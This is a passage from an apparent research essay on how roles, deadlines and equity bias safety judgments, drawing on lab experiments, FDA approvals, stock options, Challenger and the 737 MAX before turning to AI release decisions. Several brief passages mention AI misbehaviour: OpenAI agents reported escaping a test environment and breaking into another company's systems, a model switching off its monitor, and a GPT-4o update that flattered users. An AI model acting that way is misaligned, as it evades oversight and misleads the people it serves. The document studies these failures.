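The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated in public could have stopped in private, where exaggerating helped nobody and made the agent less likely to get the $3. Because the two sides' private valuations still differed, Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own biased figures.

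This conclusion is open to doubt because $3 may not make anyone think very hard, but larger rewards have failed too. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students playing prosecutors and defense lawyers could win €100 for predicting a court's ruling, and their roles still biased them. Moore and colleagues also suggest that agents may have felt they had to be consistent with what they had just said in public, and this possibility is harder to rule out. But people may also come to believe what they have said in public, and an AI company's staff make many public statements about how safe their models are.

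Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some agents received a flat $9, while others received $3 plus either a commission or a chance of up to $10 in further business from the person they represented. The flat-fee agents were biased even though they had nothing to gain from it, and the type of pay did not significantly affect the private valuations. This doesn't show that money is unimportant, because the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, and the commission was worth 50 cents for each million dollars on the price.

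The results for the flat-fee agents suggest that equity is only part of the problem at AI companies. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the effect persists after people have given up the role and any motive that came with it. If that is right, a tester who owns no shares but belongs to the launch team may still underestimate the risk, and taking away everyone's equity would only partly help.

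In another experiment, with 112 new participants, the researchers paid every agent $9 and varied how well the agents knew the buyer or seller they represented. The private valuations again differed by role, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents who never met the person they represented seemed less biased, but that difference could have been due to chance.

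These results roughly indicate how much self-interest can shift an estimate. The buyers' agents, who had reason to prefer a low number, gave valuations about 30% below the professors' in one experiment and 20% below in the other. A reviewer who lowered a risk estimate by 30% would therefore not be unusually biased by laboratory standards, although valuing a company differs from estimating the chance of a disaster. The agents were also poor at correcting other people's figures. In the experiment that varied pay, most agents who suggested changes to a valuation from their own side wanted to make it more extreme.

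### How people misjudge their own bias

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much. In the experiment that varied pay, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates accounted for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. In the other experiment, the agents' estimates accounted for about a third of the gap.

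Agents were also poor at recognizing when their valuations were accurate. They could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. In the second E-Settle experiment, 57% of them took the bet, but only 25% of the valuations were that close, and the agents did about as well at choosing when to bet as they would have by tossing a coin.

People tend to see bias in others but not in themselves, which psychologists call the "bias blind spot". This helps explain why Babcock and colleagues' warnings failed, since a warning about bias is useful only to someone who thinks it applies to them. It also means that a sincere denial is poor evidence that someone is unbiased. In 2000 an accountants' representative told American regulators, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". The speaker may have believed this, and an AI researcher who says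 the same about equity may believe it too.

### Moral seduction

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues used earlier findings of this kind to explain the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They argue that pressure to slant one's conclusions builds up so gradually that most professionals never notice it, a process they call "moral seduction".

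In their example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor ignores it, partly because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are actively hiding what they have done.

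At every step, the auditor would certainly lose income and goodwill right away by refusing, but would only risk disgrace at some unknown date by approving. In moral seduction, unlike in the normalization of deviance, people are defending their own past decisions.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also argue that having to answer to someone can make bias worse. People who must justify themselves to a boss or client whose wishes they know tend to look for reasons to agree. They think more critically when they must answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. A tester who reports to the head of a launch knows what that person wants, so having to answer to them can make the tester's bias worse.

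The theory is plausible, but the experiments lasted minutes or days, so they cannot show a drift over several years. Enron also fits the theory only in part, because at least some people at Arthur Andersen, its auditor, had noticed a problem and told the firm's leaders. Andersen had an internal Professional Standards Group to keep its auditors honest, and the leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron.

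Investigators will also find the theory hard to test. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out that regulators who look for a memo proving corrupt intent may never find one, because a sincerely biased auditor has no such intent to record. An auditor who judged correctly would leave no such memo either, so its absence can't show whether an auditor was biased.

### Not asking, hurrying and sharing the blame

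People can also avoid learning something that would oblige them to act. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), students chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, students saw whether they would get $6 or $5 but not what the stranger would get. The $6 option was equally likely to be good or bad for the stranger, and students could click a button to find out for free. About 44% didn't click. When the hidden payoffs matched those in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

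These students didn't knowingly choose to harm anyone, as an amoral calculator would, and they needn't have held a false belief, as a sincere underestimator would. Many experiments have since replicated the result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis covering more than 6,500 participants, found that about 40% avoided the information and that generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could remain ignorant. The information in these experiments was free, whereas a better safety test might take three weeks.

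Haste can have a similar effect without any money at stake. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students to a nearby building to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed an actor slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who thought they were late.

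Only ten students were in the greatest hurry, so the exact percentages mean little, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect of the parable. Darley and Batson did not think the hurried students were callous. Some seemed torn between helping the man and helping the researcher who was relying on them, and others did not realize he might need help until they had passed him. Production pressure could affect testers in both ways, by giving them a competing duty and by leaving them no time to think about an odd result.

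Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied shared responsibility by offering participants money to let laboratory mice die. Some participants each decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one person took the money. Significantly more people took it in the groups. The same pattern appeared when the choice concerned a charity instead of mice. People's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter were a main cause of the difference.

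Those beliefs may well have been correct. If one of the other seven was going to take the money anyway, refusing would have saved no mice, just as a tester may be right that objecting will probably not stop a release. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, tested the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will". People were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could take their place, but only where no social norm condemned the act. An AI developer may therefore find this excuse easier to use while the industry has not agreed on which releases are unacceptable.

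### Evidence of honesty, and failed replications

People are much more honest than a theory of pure self-interest predicts. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined data from 90 experiments involving more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch a liar, yet on average people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Higher payments made little difference to how honestly people reported.

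The die-roll results are good evidence against treating most people as amoral calculators, at least for sums up to about $50. They are weaker evidence against sincere bias, because people know what they rolled, whereas two honest testers can disagree about why a model switched off its monitor.

Some findings on self-serving belief have also failed to replicate, so people who stand to gain from a conclusion evidently don't always come to believe it. A 2015 study reported that people who could take more of a partner's money became more likely to think the partner was corrupt. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with more participants and did not find this effect. If anything, participants' beliefs were biased in the opposite direction.

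Research on how to make people more honest has a worse record. Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. The original researchers and others published a failed replication in 2020. A year later, the methodologists behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in the paper's car insurance study, and the journal retracted the paper. Max Bazerman, who worked with Moore on the experiments with auditors and agents, co-wrote both the retracted paper and the failed replication. The retraction did not involve data from his experiments with Moore.

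Another well-known study, by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), found that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. In a replication coordinated by Verschuere and colleagues (2018), whose main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants, trying to recall the commandments made no detectable difference. Both failures concern simple ways to improve behavior, so they don't undermine the evidence that roles bias judgment. They are consistent with Spamann's finding that a reminder to be neutral has little effect. These results give an AI company little reason to expect much from an ethics pledge at the start of a release meeting.

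The effect of an assigned role on predictions has the broadest support of the findings on bias, because separate research groups have found it with different cases and participants. The finding that people avoid free information is also well replicated. The effect on settlement is probably smaller than the 1995 experiment suggested. The figures on hurry still come mainly from 40 theology students.

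### From student volunteers to a release decision

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that defendants in the 1995 lawsuit experiment had $10 to bargain with and could win $1 for an accurate guess. Equity at a leading AI company can be worth millions of times as much. Nobody can extrapolate from these experiments to AI companies, and larger stakes could either strengthen or weaken the bias, since they also give people more reason to get the answer right.

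The timing of the rewards probably matters more than their size. In the laboratory, people learned within the hour whether they had been rewarded for accuracy. At an AI company, the benefits of a launch arrive soon, while the penalty for underestimating a rare catastrophe may come years later or never. Moore and colleagues expect immediate rewards to influence people more than delayed consequences. They acknowledge that none of their participants faced lawsuits or punishment for fraud, which might make real professionals more careful.

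Expertise seems to offer limited protection. The auditors were biased, and Stark and Milyavsky describe research on about 2,000 California civil trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants did worse at trial than the settlement they had rejected. More experienced lawyers made such errors just as often. (Those rates overstate how often lawyers misjudge cases in general, because cases that settle sensibly never reach trial.) Babcock and colleagues suggest that experience would help only if people repeatedly got worse results than they expected and blamed their own judgment instead of an unfair judge. AI testers can learn this way from common failures, such as wrong answers, but not from catastrophes that have never happened.

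Most of these experiments studied people judging alone, whereas a release usually involves a group. A group can correct bias if its members lean in different directions. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, neither the buyers' agents nor the sellers' agents were accurate, but their errors nearly canceled out. The midpoint between the two sides' average valuations was $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, close to the professors' $14 million. If only the buyers' agents in the first experiment had met, their average would have been $9.8 million however many attended. A release meeting where everyone gains from the launch is more like a meeting of only buyers' agents.

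## Records from other industries: stock options, deadlines, Challenger and the 737 MAX

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had only a few dollars at stake. Drug regulators, chief executives and rocket engineers make safety decisions that affect careers, fortunes and lives, and researchers can compare those decisions with the injuries, recalls and deaths that followed. But nobody assigned the deadlines or the stock options at random, so a link between pressure and harm in these records could have some other cause.

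### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The agency had six months for drugs that filled an urgent need and 12 months, later cut to 10, for most others. Drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, but it could lose tens of millions of dollars if it missed too many deadlines.

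The deadlines changed the timing of drug approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculated in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that, under the deadlines, an urgent drug in its sixth month of review was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month. Before the deadlines, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

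*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were less safe. Of these drugs, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA objected that the researchers had made mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

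Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected figures, which also include newer data. Of 88 drugs approved just before a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change the result considerably. Before the revision, the first rate was almost five times the second, and afterward it was three times the second.

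The 2012 study covered 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for the other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 32.

The main alternative explanation is that dangerous drugs take longer to review. A drug might reach the deadline because its side effects worried the reviewers, and those side effects might later harm patients. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing drugs that were alike in other respects. They also compared last-minute approvals with drugs that had reached a similar point in their review before the deadlines existed. The link between last-minute approval and later harm remained, although the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out differences they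 did not measure.

They suspect that rushing does the most harm at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. AI developers may face a similar problem if they finish a system card just before a launch.

FDA reviewers don't earn a share of a drug's sales, and they might rush even without the threat to the agency's budget. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, though regulators have no explicit incentive to finish by then. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20% of approvals come in the December surges, whereas an even spread would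 put about 8% in the whole month. Patients who took drugs approved in the surges had more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. A launch date might therefore make an AI company's testers less careful even if they owned no equity and nobody would punish a delay.

The deadlines also got useful drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits may have outweighed the harm.

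### Chief executives with stock options

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the shares rise to $70, the holder can make $20 a share. If the shares are below $50 when the option expires, it is worthless, whether they are at $30 or $10. Company boards grant options partly to make cautious chief executives bolder.

In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) argued that options also make chief executives less careful about safety. They followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, all at companies regulated by the FDA. These companies made food, drinks, personal care products, drugs and medical devices (Morgenson, 2015, *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*). When options made up more of a chief executive's pay over two years, the company was more likely to recall a product the next year, and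 it had more recalls. The researchers counted only recalls of products that could harm people's health.

This pattern could arise without any carelessness, because boards may grant the most options where they want the most risk. A company developing a new kind of implant may want a bolder chief executive than a company selling an established product would, and it may also have more recalls no matter who runs it.

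A later study, *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024), deals with this problem better. It examined 1,916 American companies between 2000 and 2018 and measured how much each chief executive's wealth would grow if the share price became more volatile, which is the incentive that options create. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with 6.7% more violations of workplace safety and labor rules. The average company had about 0.4 violations a year, so this is about one more violation per company every 37 years. Violations also fell after a 2005 accounting rule led companies to grant fewer options. This is better evidence that the options were a cause, because the rule had nothing to do with safety.

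*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a summary from the researchers' university, reports that stock options had almost no effect on chief executives who had founded their companies. Wowak and colleagues suggest that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. This is limited reassurance about Anthropic, which one of its founders runs, because a company that issues a recall admits that something went wrong, and it can put that off. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* reports that medical device companies recall faulty products more slowly when their chief executives own larger stakes, especially when the fault is severe. Founders tend to own large stakes, so a low number of recalls at their companies may partly reflect a reluctance to announce them.

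The delays were also costly, because the share price fell further when a recall came late. A chief executive with a large stake who delayed may therefore have misjudged their own interests. (They may also have judged correctly that some faults would never come to light, in which case delay could pay on average.)

Option holders can have as much to lose as shareholders when the share price falls. Anthropic's staff can exercise their options at an average of $2.91, far below the offering price of $83. If the shares fell from $83 to $60, they would lose $23 on each option, just as a shareholder would on each share. The findings on option pay apply better to recent recruits whose options have an exercise price close to the current share price.

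### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

A company's share price can fall sharply when it narrowly misses analysts' earnings forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's summary of their research, gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a quarterly earnings forecast by a penny.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether workers are injured more often when companies try to avoid missing earnings forecasts. Using 35,350 annual injury records from individual workplaces at 868 companies, they found that the injury rate was about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider translates this into about one worker in 24 injured each year, compared with one in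 27 at the other companies.

Caskey and Ozel found more injuries where output per worker had risen. This could happen without any manager cutting corners, because a late rush of orders could help a company just meet its forecast and also tire its workers, who would then have more accidents. But they also found more injuries where companies had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which a rush of orders would not explain. They infer that some of those cuts affected training and safety oversight.

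The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. An amoral calculator would behave this way, protecting workers when injuries are expensive. Magelssen (2017), in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, similarly writes that managers may risk workers' health "to please investors". Caskey and Ozel suggest in their own summary that managers and workers lost sight of safety while trying to meet the target, and that higher costs made injuries harder to overlook. The data fit both explanations because they don't show what managers believed.

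On either explanation, companies had fewer extra injuries where injuries cost them more. A financial penalty may therefore help even with people who sincerely underestimate a risk, if it keeps reminding them of the risk. Workplace injuries are common enough for penalties to serve as reminders, but a penalty for an AI catastrophe would not serve as one, because no company would have paid it before.

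### Stock options and employees' silence

Equity could also discourage ordinary employees from reporting misconduct. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied companies whose shareholders had accused them of publishing false accounts. An employee who exposes false accounts can expect the share price to fall and their own options to lose value.

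CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes the sample as 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies. From the start of the alleged misreporting until its discovery, these companies granted their rank-and-file staff options worth an average of 2.49% of all shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. They also granted more than they had in other years, an increase that Fortune (2017) puts at 14%. The accused companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

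Call and colleagues conclude that options discourage whistleblowing, and that managers have a reason to grant them for this purpose. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a critic at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and says further research must rule out other explanations. For example, a company short of cash may pay its staff in options and also have reason to falsify its accounts. Overvalued shares could also explain both, since they make options attractive and give managers a high share price to defend.

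Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found a related pattern in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*. When companies give staff more options, the companies do more to manage their reported earnings through real business decisions, such as cutting spending. The researchers tested whether a shortage of cash or overvalued shares explained the link, and neither did. The link was also weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely. These results make Call and colleagues' interpretation more plausible, but they don't show that anyone stayed silent because of their options.

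Staff options can also improve safety. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found that options lower injury rates, probably because employees stay longer and cooperate more. The researchers ruled out the possibility that employees with options were merely reporting fewer safety problems.

Like Chircop and colleagues, Chen and colleagues relied partly on the 2005 accounting rule. Chircop and colleagues assumed that the rule could affect violations only through chief executives' pay, but if Chen and colleagues are right, it also affected safety by reducing ordinary employees' stock options. The two effects would work in opposite directions, so each study may have underestimated the effect it tested.

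Stock options may improve factory safety and still discourage whistleblowing about false accounts, because the two problems affect employees differently. Factory accidents injure workers and damage the company's performance, so employees with options have two reasons to prevent them. False accounts keep the options' value high until someone exposes the fraud. A doubtful safety evaluation at an AI company is probably more like false accounts than a factory hazard, because reporting it could lower the share price, while any harm would fall mostly on people outside the company.

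### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared the seals would fail in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they used data from earlier flights to recommend against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The seals failed, and Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

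The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Its report described production pressure, rule violations and an agency that kept flying despite a known flaw. The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of an organization that broke its own rules, and at first she thought she had found one. It looked to her like the work of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

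Vaughan changed her mind after reading the commission's source documents in the National Archives. She decided that the investigators had not understood the technical language NASA's managers used, and so had misunderstood how the managers made decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the managers had reached the wrong decision by following NASA's procedures.

NASA had known about problems with the O-rings since the late 1970s. Engineers couldn't observe the seals in flight, so they examined them when the boosters came back and tried to fix what had gone wrong, for example by adding a heat-resistant putty. New damage appeared, they fixed that too, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA came to classify the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1985, O-rings eroded during another cold-weather launch but held, and managers took this as a reason to expect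 them to hold again. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that this continued "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

By the night before the Challenger launch, a warning about O-rings was no longer unusual. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) add in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and that pressure to keep to the schedule had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now those who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe, and they didn't have enough cold-weather data to do so.

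### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Airbus announced the A320neo, an updated version of its most popular airliner, Boeing had to choose between designing a new plane and modifying the 737. As Barkett and colleagues explain, a modified 737 would be faster and cheaper to produce. Regulators could also certify it as a variant of the existing plane, which would spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Boeing was confident enough of this to promise Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

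The 737 MAX had larger engines than older 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane had pitched up too steeply. If the MAX had handled very differently, Boeing would have found it harder to argue that pilots needed little new training.

MCAS began as a minor system that would act only in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the plane and made it rely on a single sensor. The company assessed each change and found it acceptable, but the changes let one faulty sensor make the software push the nose down again and again. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

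The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for checking the design, but it relied on Boeing employees, acting as its authorized representatives, for much of the safety analysis and certification. The FAA and Boeing had worked together for decades, mostly with good results, and trust had replaced independent checks. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns about the certification process.

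The employees who did this checking had a conflict of interest, even if they were honest. They also answered to an employer whose wishes they knew, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues expect accountability to make bias worse in that situation.

### Four mechanisms and how well they fit AI companies

Barkett and colleagues use research on organizational failures to identify four mechanisms that make dangerous practices normal: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are at work in AI companies, though the evidence for each differs.

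Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and eventually the people who want to slow down have to prove their case. Barkett and colleagues write that this reversal has already happened in AI. They rely largely on arguments about technological races, including a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues and a 2014 book. These arguments can explain why the burden of proof might shift, but they aren't evidence that it has. Some safety frameworks still formally put the burden on the developer. Anthropic, for example, had to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a risk threshold. Outsiders would need records of release meetings to know whether staff still demand that proof a few days before a launch.

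False assurance comes from treating the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. A safe flight is some evidence that flying is safe, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling this inference logically invalid. But it is weak evidence against a moderate risk. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 20% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been less than 1%, so NASA could reasonably reject a risk that high. With a 4% chance of disaster per flight, it would have been 38%.

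A run of harmless AI releases is even weaker evidence, because each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not. The developers' record also includes a warning from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. NASA had many warnings too, and treated each one as a problem it had solved.

Structural secrecy means that an organization's ordinary divisions keep information from the people who need it. Barkett and colleagues' main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators had long dealt with minor faults through informal workarounds that nobody systematically reported or analyzed. When a valve stuck open, their instruments gave contradictory readings, and they made decisions without understanding the state of the reactor. People elsewhere in the system had information that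 could have helped, but it didn't reach the operators.

For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. Those resignations are poor evidence of secrecy, because leaders may have heard the researchers' concerns and disagreed with them or given them little weight. Challenger is a clearer case because the presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against it. The NASA managers who heard the warning had not passed it on. The equivalent at an AI company would be a serious test result that the people who approved a release never saw.

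Oversight erodes when a regulator comes to depend on the company it regulates. AI companies define, run and enforce most of their own safety evaluations, which resembles Boeing's position. But the FAA handed Boeing work that it had the authority and experience to do itself, whereas AI regulators have never had much oversight, though California, New York and the European Union have recently added some. Barkett and colleagues argue more persuasively that the expertise needed to evaluate advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them, so outsiders may fall further behind even as their legal powers grow.

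The theory also assumes a standard from which people can deviate. NASA knew how its O-rings were supposed to perform, but AI companies are still working out what a safe model looks like. A company that relaxes a safety rule may be drifting, or it may have learned that the rule was unnecessary. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether companies revise their rules after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. This would be useful, but findings and competitors' moves often come in the same month, and a company under pressure may sincerely believe that a new finding justifies the change it already wanted to make.

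AI companies discuss catastrophic risk much more openly than NASA did before Challenger, which might make them less likely to become complacent. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organization stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's later history supports their view. The agency changed its procedures, technology and decision-making after 1986, but in 2003 insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing seven more astronauts. Foam had caused problems on four earlier launches, and NASA had assessed and addressed them each time. Vaughan blames a culture that the reforms had not changed.

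### Amoral calculators or sincere believers

The commission's account and Vaughan's imply different remedies, because the threat of punishment might have stopped managers who knew they were risking the astronauts' lives, but not managers who thought the shuttle was safe.

Vaughan's best evidence is that NASA's staff openly documented the O-ring damage for years, when people who knew they were doing wrong would have had reason not to. Vaughan also points out that the disaster surprised the managers as much as everyone else. Their surprise is less convincing evidence, because a manager who knowingly accepted a one-in-twenty risk would also have expected the flight to succeed.

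The managers' own interests also fit Vaughan's account. The flight carried a schoolteacher, and much of the country was watching. A disaster was likely to ruin the careers of those who had approved the launch, while another delay would have been embarrassing. A selfish manager who believed the engineers' warnings would probably have delayed the launch.

Thiokol's managers are harder to judge. Gradual drift can explain why they tolerated O-ring damage for years, but not why they overruled their own engineers in a single evening. They may have knowingly put an important contract ahead of safety. Or, with a displeased customer on the phone, they may have sincerely found the thin data unconvincing. In experiments, lawyers and auditors shifted their judgments under much less pressure.

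In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's MCAS software. (Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.) But someone could deliberately hide facts from a regulator to avoid a training requirement because they believed that the software was safe and the training pointless. An AI developer could likewise mislead an outside auditor about a test result while believing that the model was harmless, so proof of the lie would not show that the developer understood the danger.

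Barkett and colleagues argue that people find the amoral calculator a comfortable explanation because it blames a few bad individuals. Normalization of deviance can also be comfortable, especially for managers who want to blame the organization. Vaughan's evidence that people at NASA were sincere comes from years of the agency's records, and drawing the same conclusion about Boeing or an AI company would require similar internal evidence.

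### Why disasters can't show how often pressure leads to disaster

Because investigators study organizations that have failed, they can easily mistake a common condition for a cause. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 engineering projects are under heavy schedule pressure, and that 2% of projects end in disaster whether or not they are under pressure. There will be 16 disasters with heavy pressure and four without it. An investigator who studies only those 20 disasters will find heavy pressure in 80% of them and may well blame it, even though it made no difference. To discover the mistake, the investigator would have to look at the 980 projects that ended safely, 80% of which were also under heavy pressure.

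Barkett and colleagues accept this limit. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and they write that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review gathered studies that had applied the concept, so it can't show how many organizations avoid such drift, or how many drift for decades without an accident.

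Hindsight also makes every earlier report of O-ring damage look like a missed warning, because investigators know that an O-ring failure destroyed Challenger. At the time, NASA's engineers had to pick out those reports from reports of many other faults, most of which never caused an accident.

The statistical studies avoid this error because they include companies where nothing went wrong, such as the many in Wowak and colleagues' sample that had no recalls. These studies can therefore estimate how much more often harm occurs under pressure, and their estimates range from about 7% more workplace violations to three times the rate of serious drug problems. But they measure harms that happen every year, and a company that neglects machine guards to meet its earnings target is not necessarily any closer to a catastrophe.

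To estimate how often pressure leads AI developers to make bad decisions, researchers would need a list of every unclear warning raised before a release, including those that companies ignored without harm. Companies hold most of those records, and so far the public has mainly learned about decisions that went wrong or that somebody chose to disclose.

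## Release and testing decisions at AI companies

Researchers could study drug approvals and the Challenger launch because laws and official inquiries had opened the records. Nobody has opened AI companies' records in the same way, but researchers can reconstruct a few decisions from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own reports. For each decision, it helps to ask what people knew at the time, who gained from going ahead, and who could have stopped it. It is harder to tell whether ignorance, honest disagreement or poor process could explain the decision just as well as self-interest.

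### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that safety testers had to fit their work into one week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for a ChatGPT user go further and allege that OpenAI compressed months of testing into that week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled the safety team because of competition from other AI companies.

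OpenAI told the *Post* that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week had been long enough to complete the tests, but this was not the best way to do them.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The testers finished their work, the model passed, and no public evidence shows that leaders ignored a danger the testers had found. The company gained attention by launching just ahead of Google, and its leaders could have chosen a later date.

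Commercial interest best explains the timing of the launch, because launching a day before a rival's conference has no safety benefit. This doesn't show that the same interest distorted the test results. Employees had expected the model to pass, and someone who sincerely expected that could think a week of testing was enough. But a tester with an unclear result would have had to ask colleagues to cancel a launch they were already planning to celebrate.

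The lawsuit is weaker evidence about the launch than it appears. Four days after the launch, a senior safety researcher who was leaving the company published a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but the lawyers' account places this warning before the rushed release. The lawyers also argue that GPT-4o exploited their client's deteriorating mental state, but the hurried tests mainly covered dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Another month of the same tests might not have revealed how the model treated a distressed user.

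### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an April 2025 update to the model, released almost a year after the original launch. The updated model praised users' bad ideas and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

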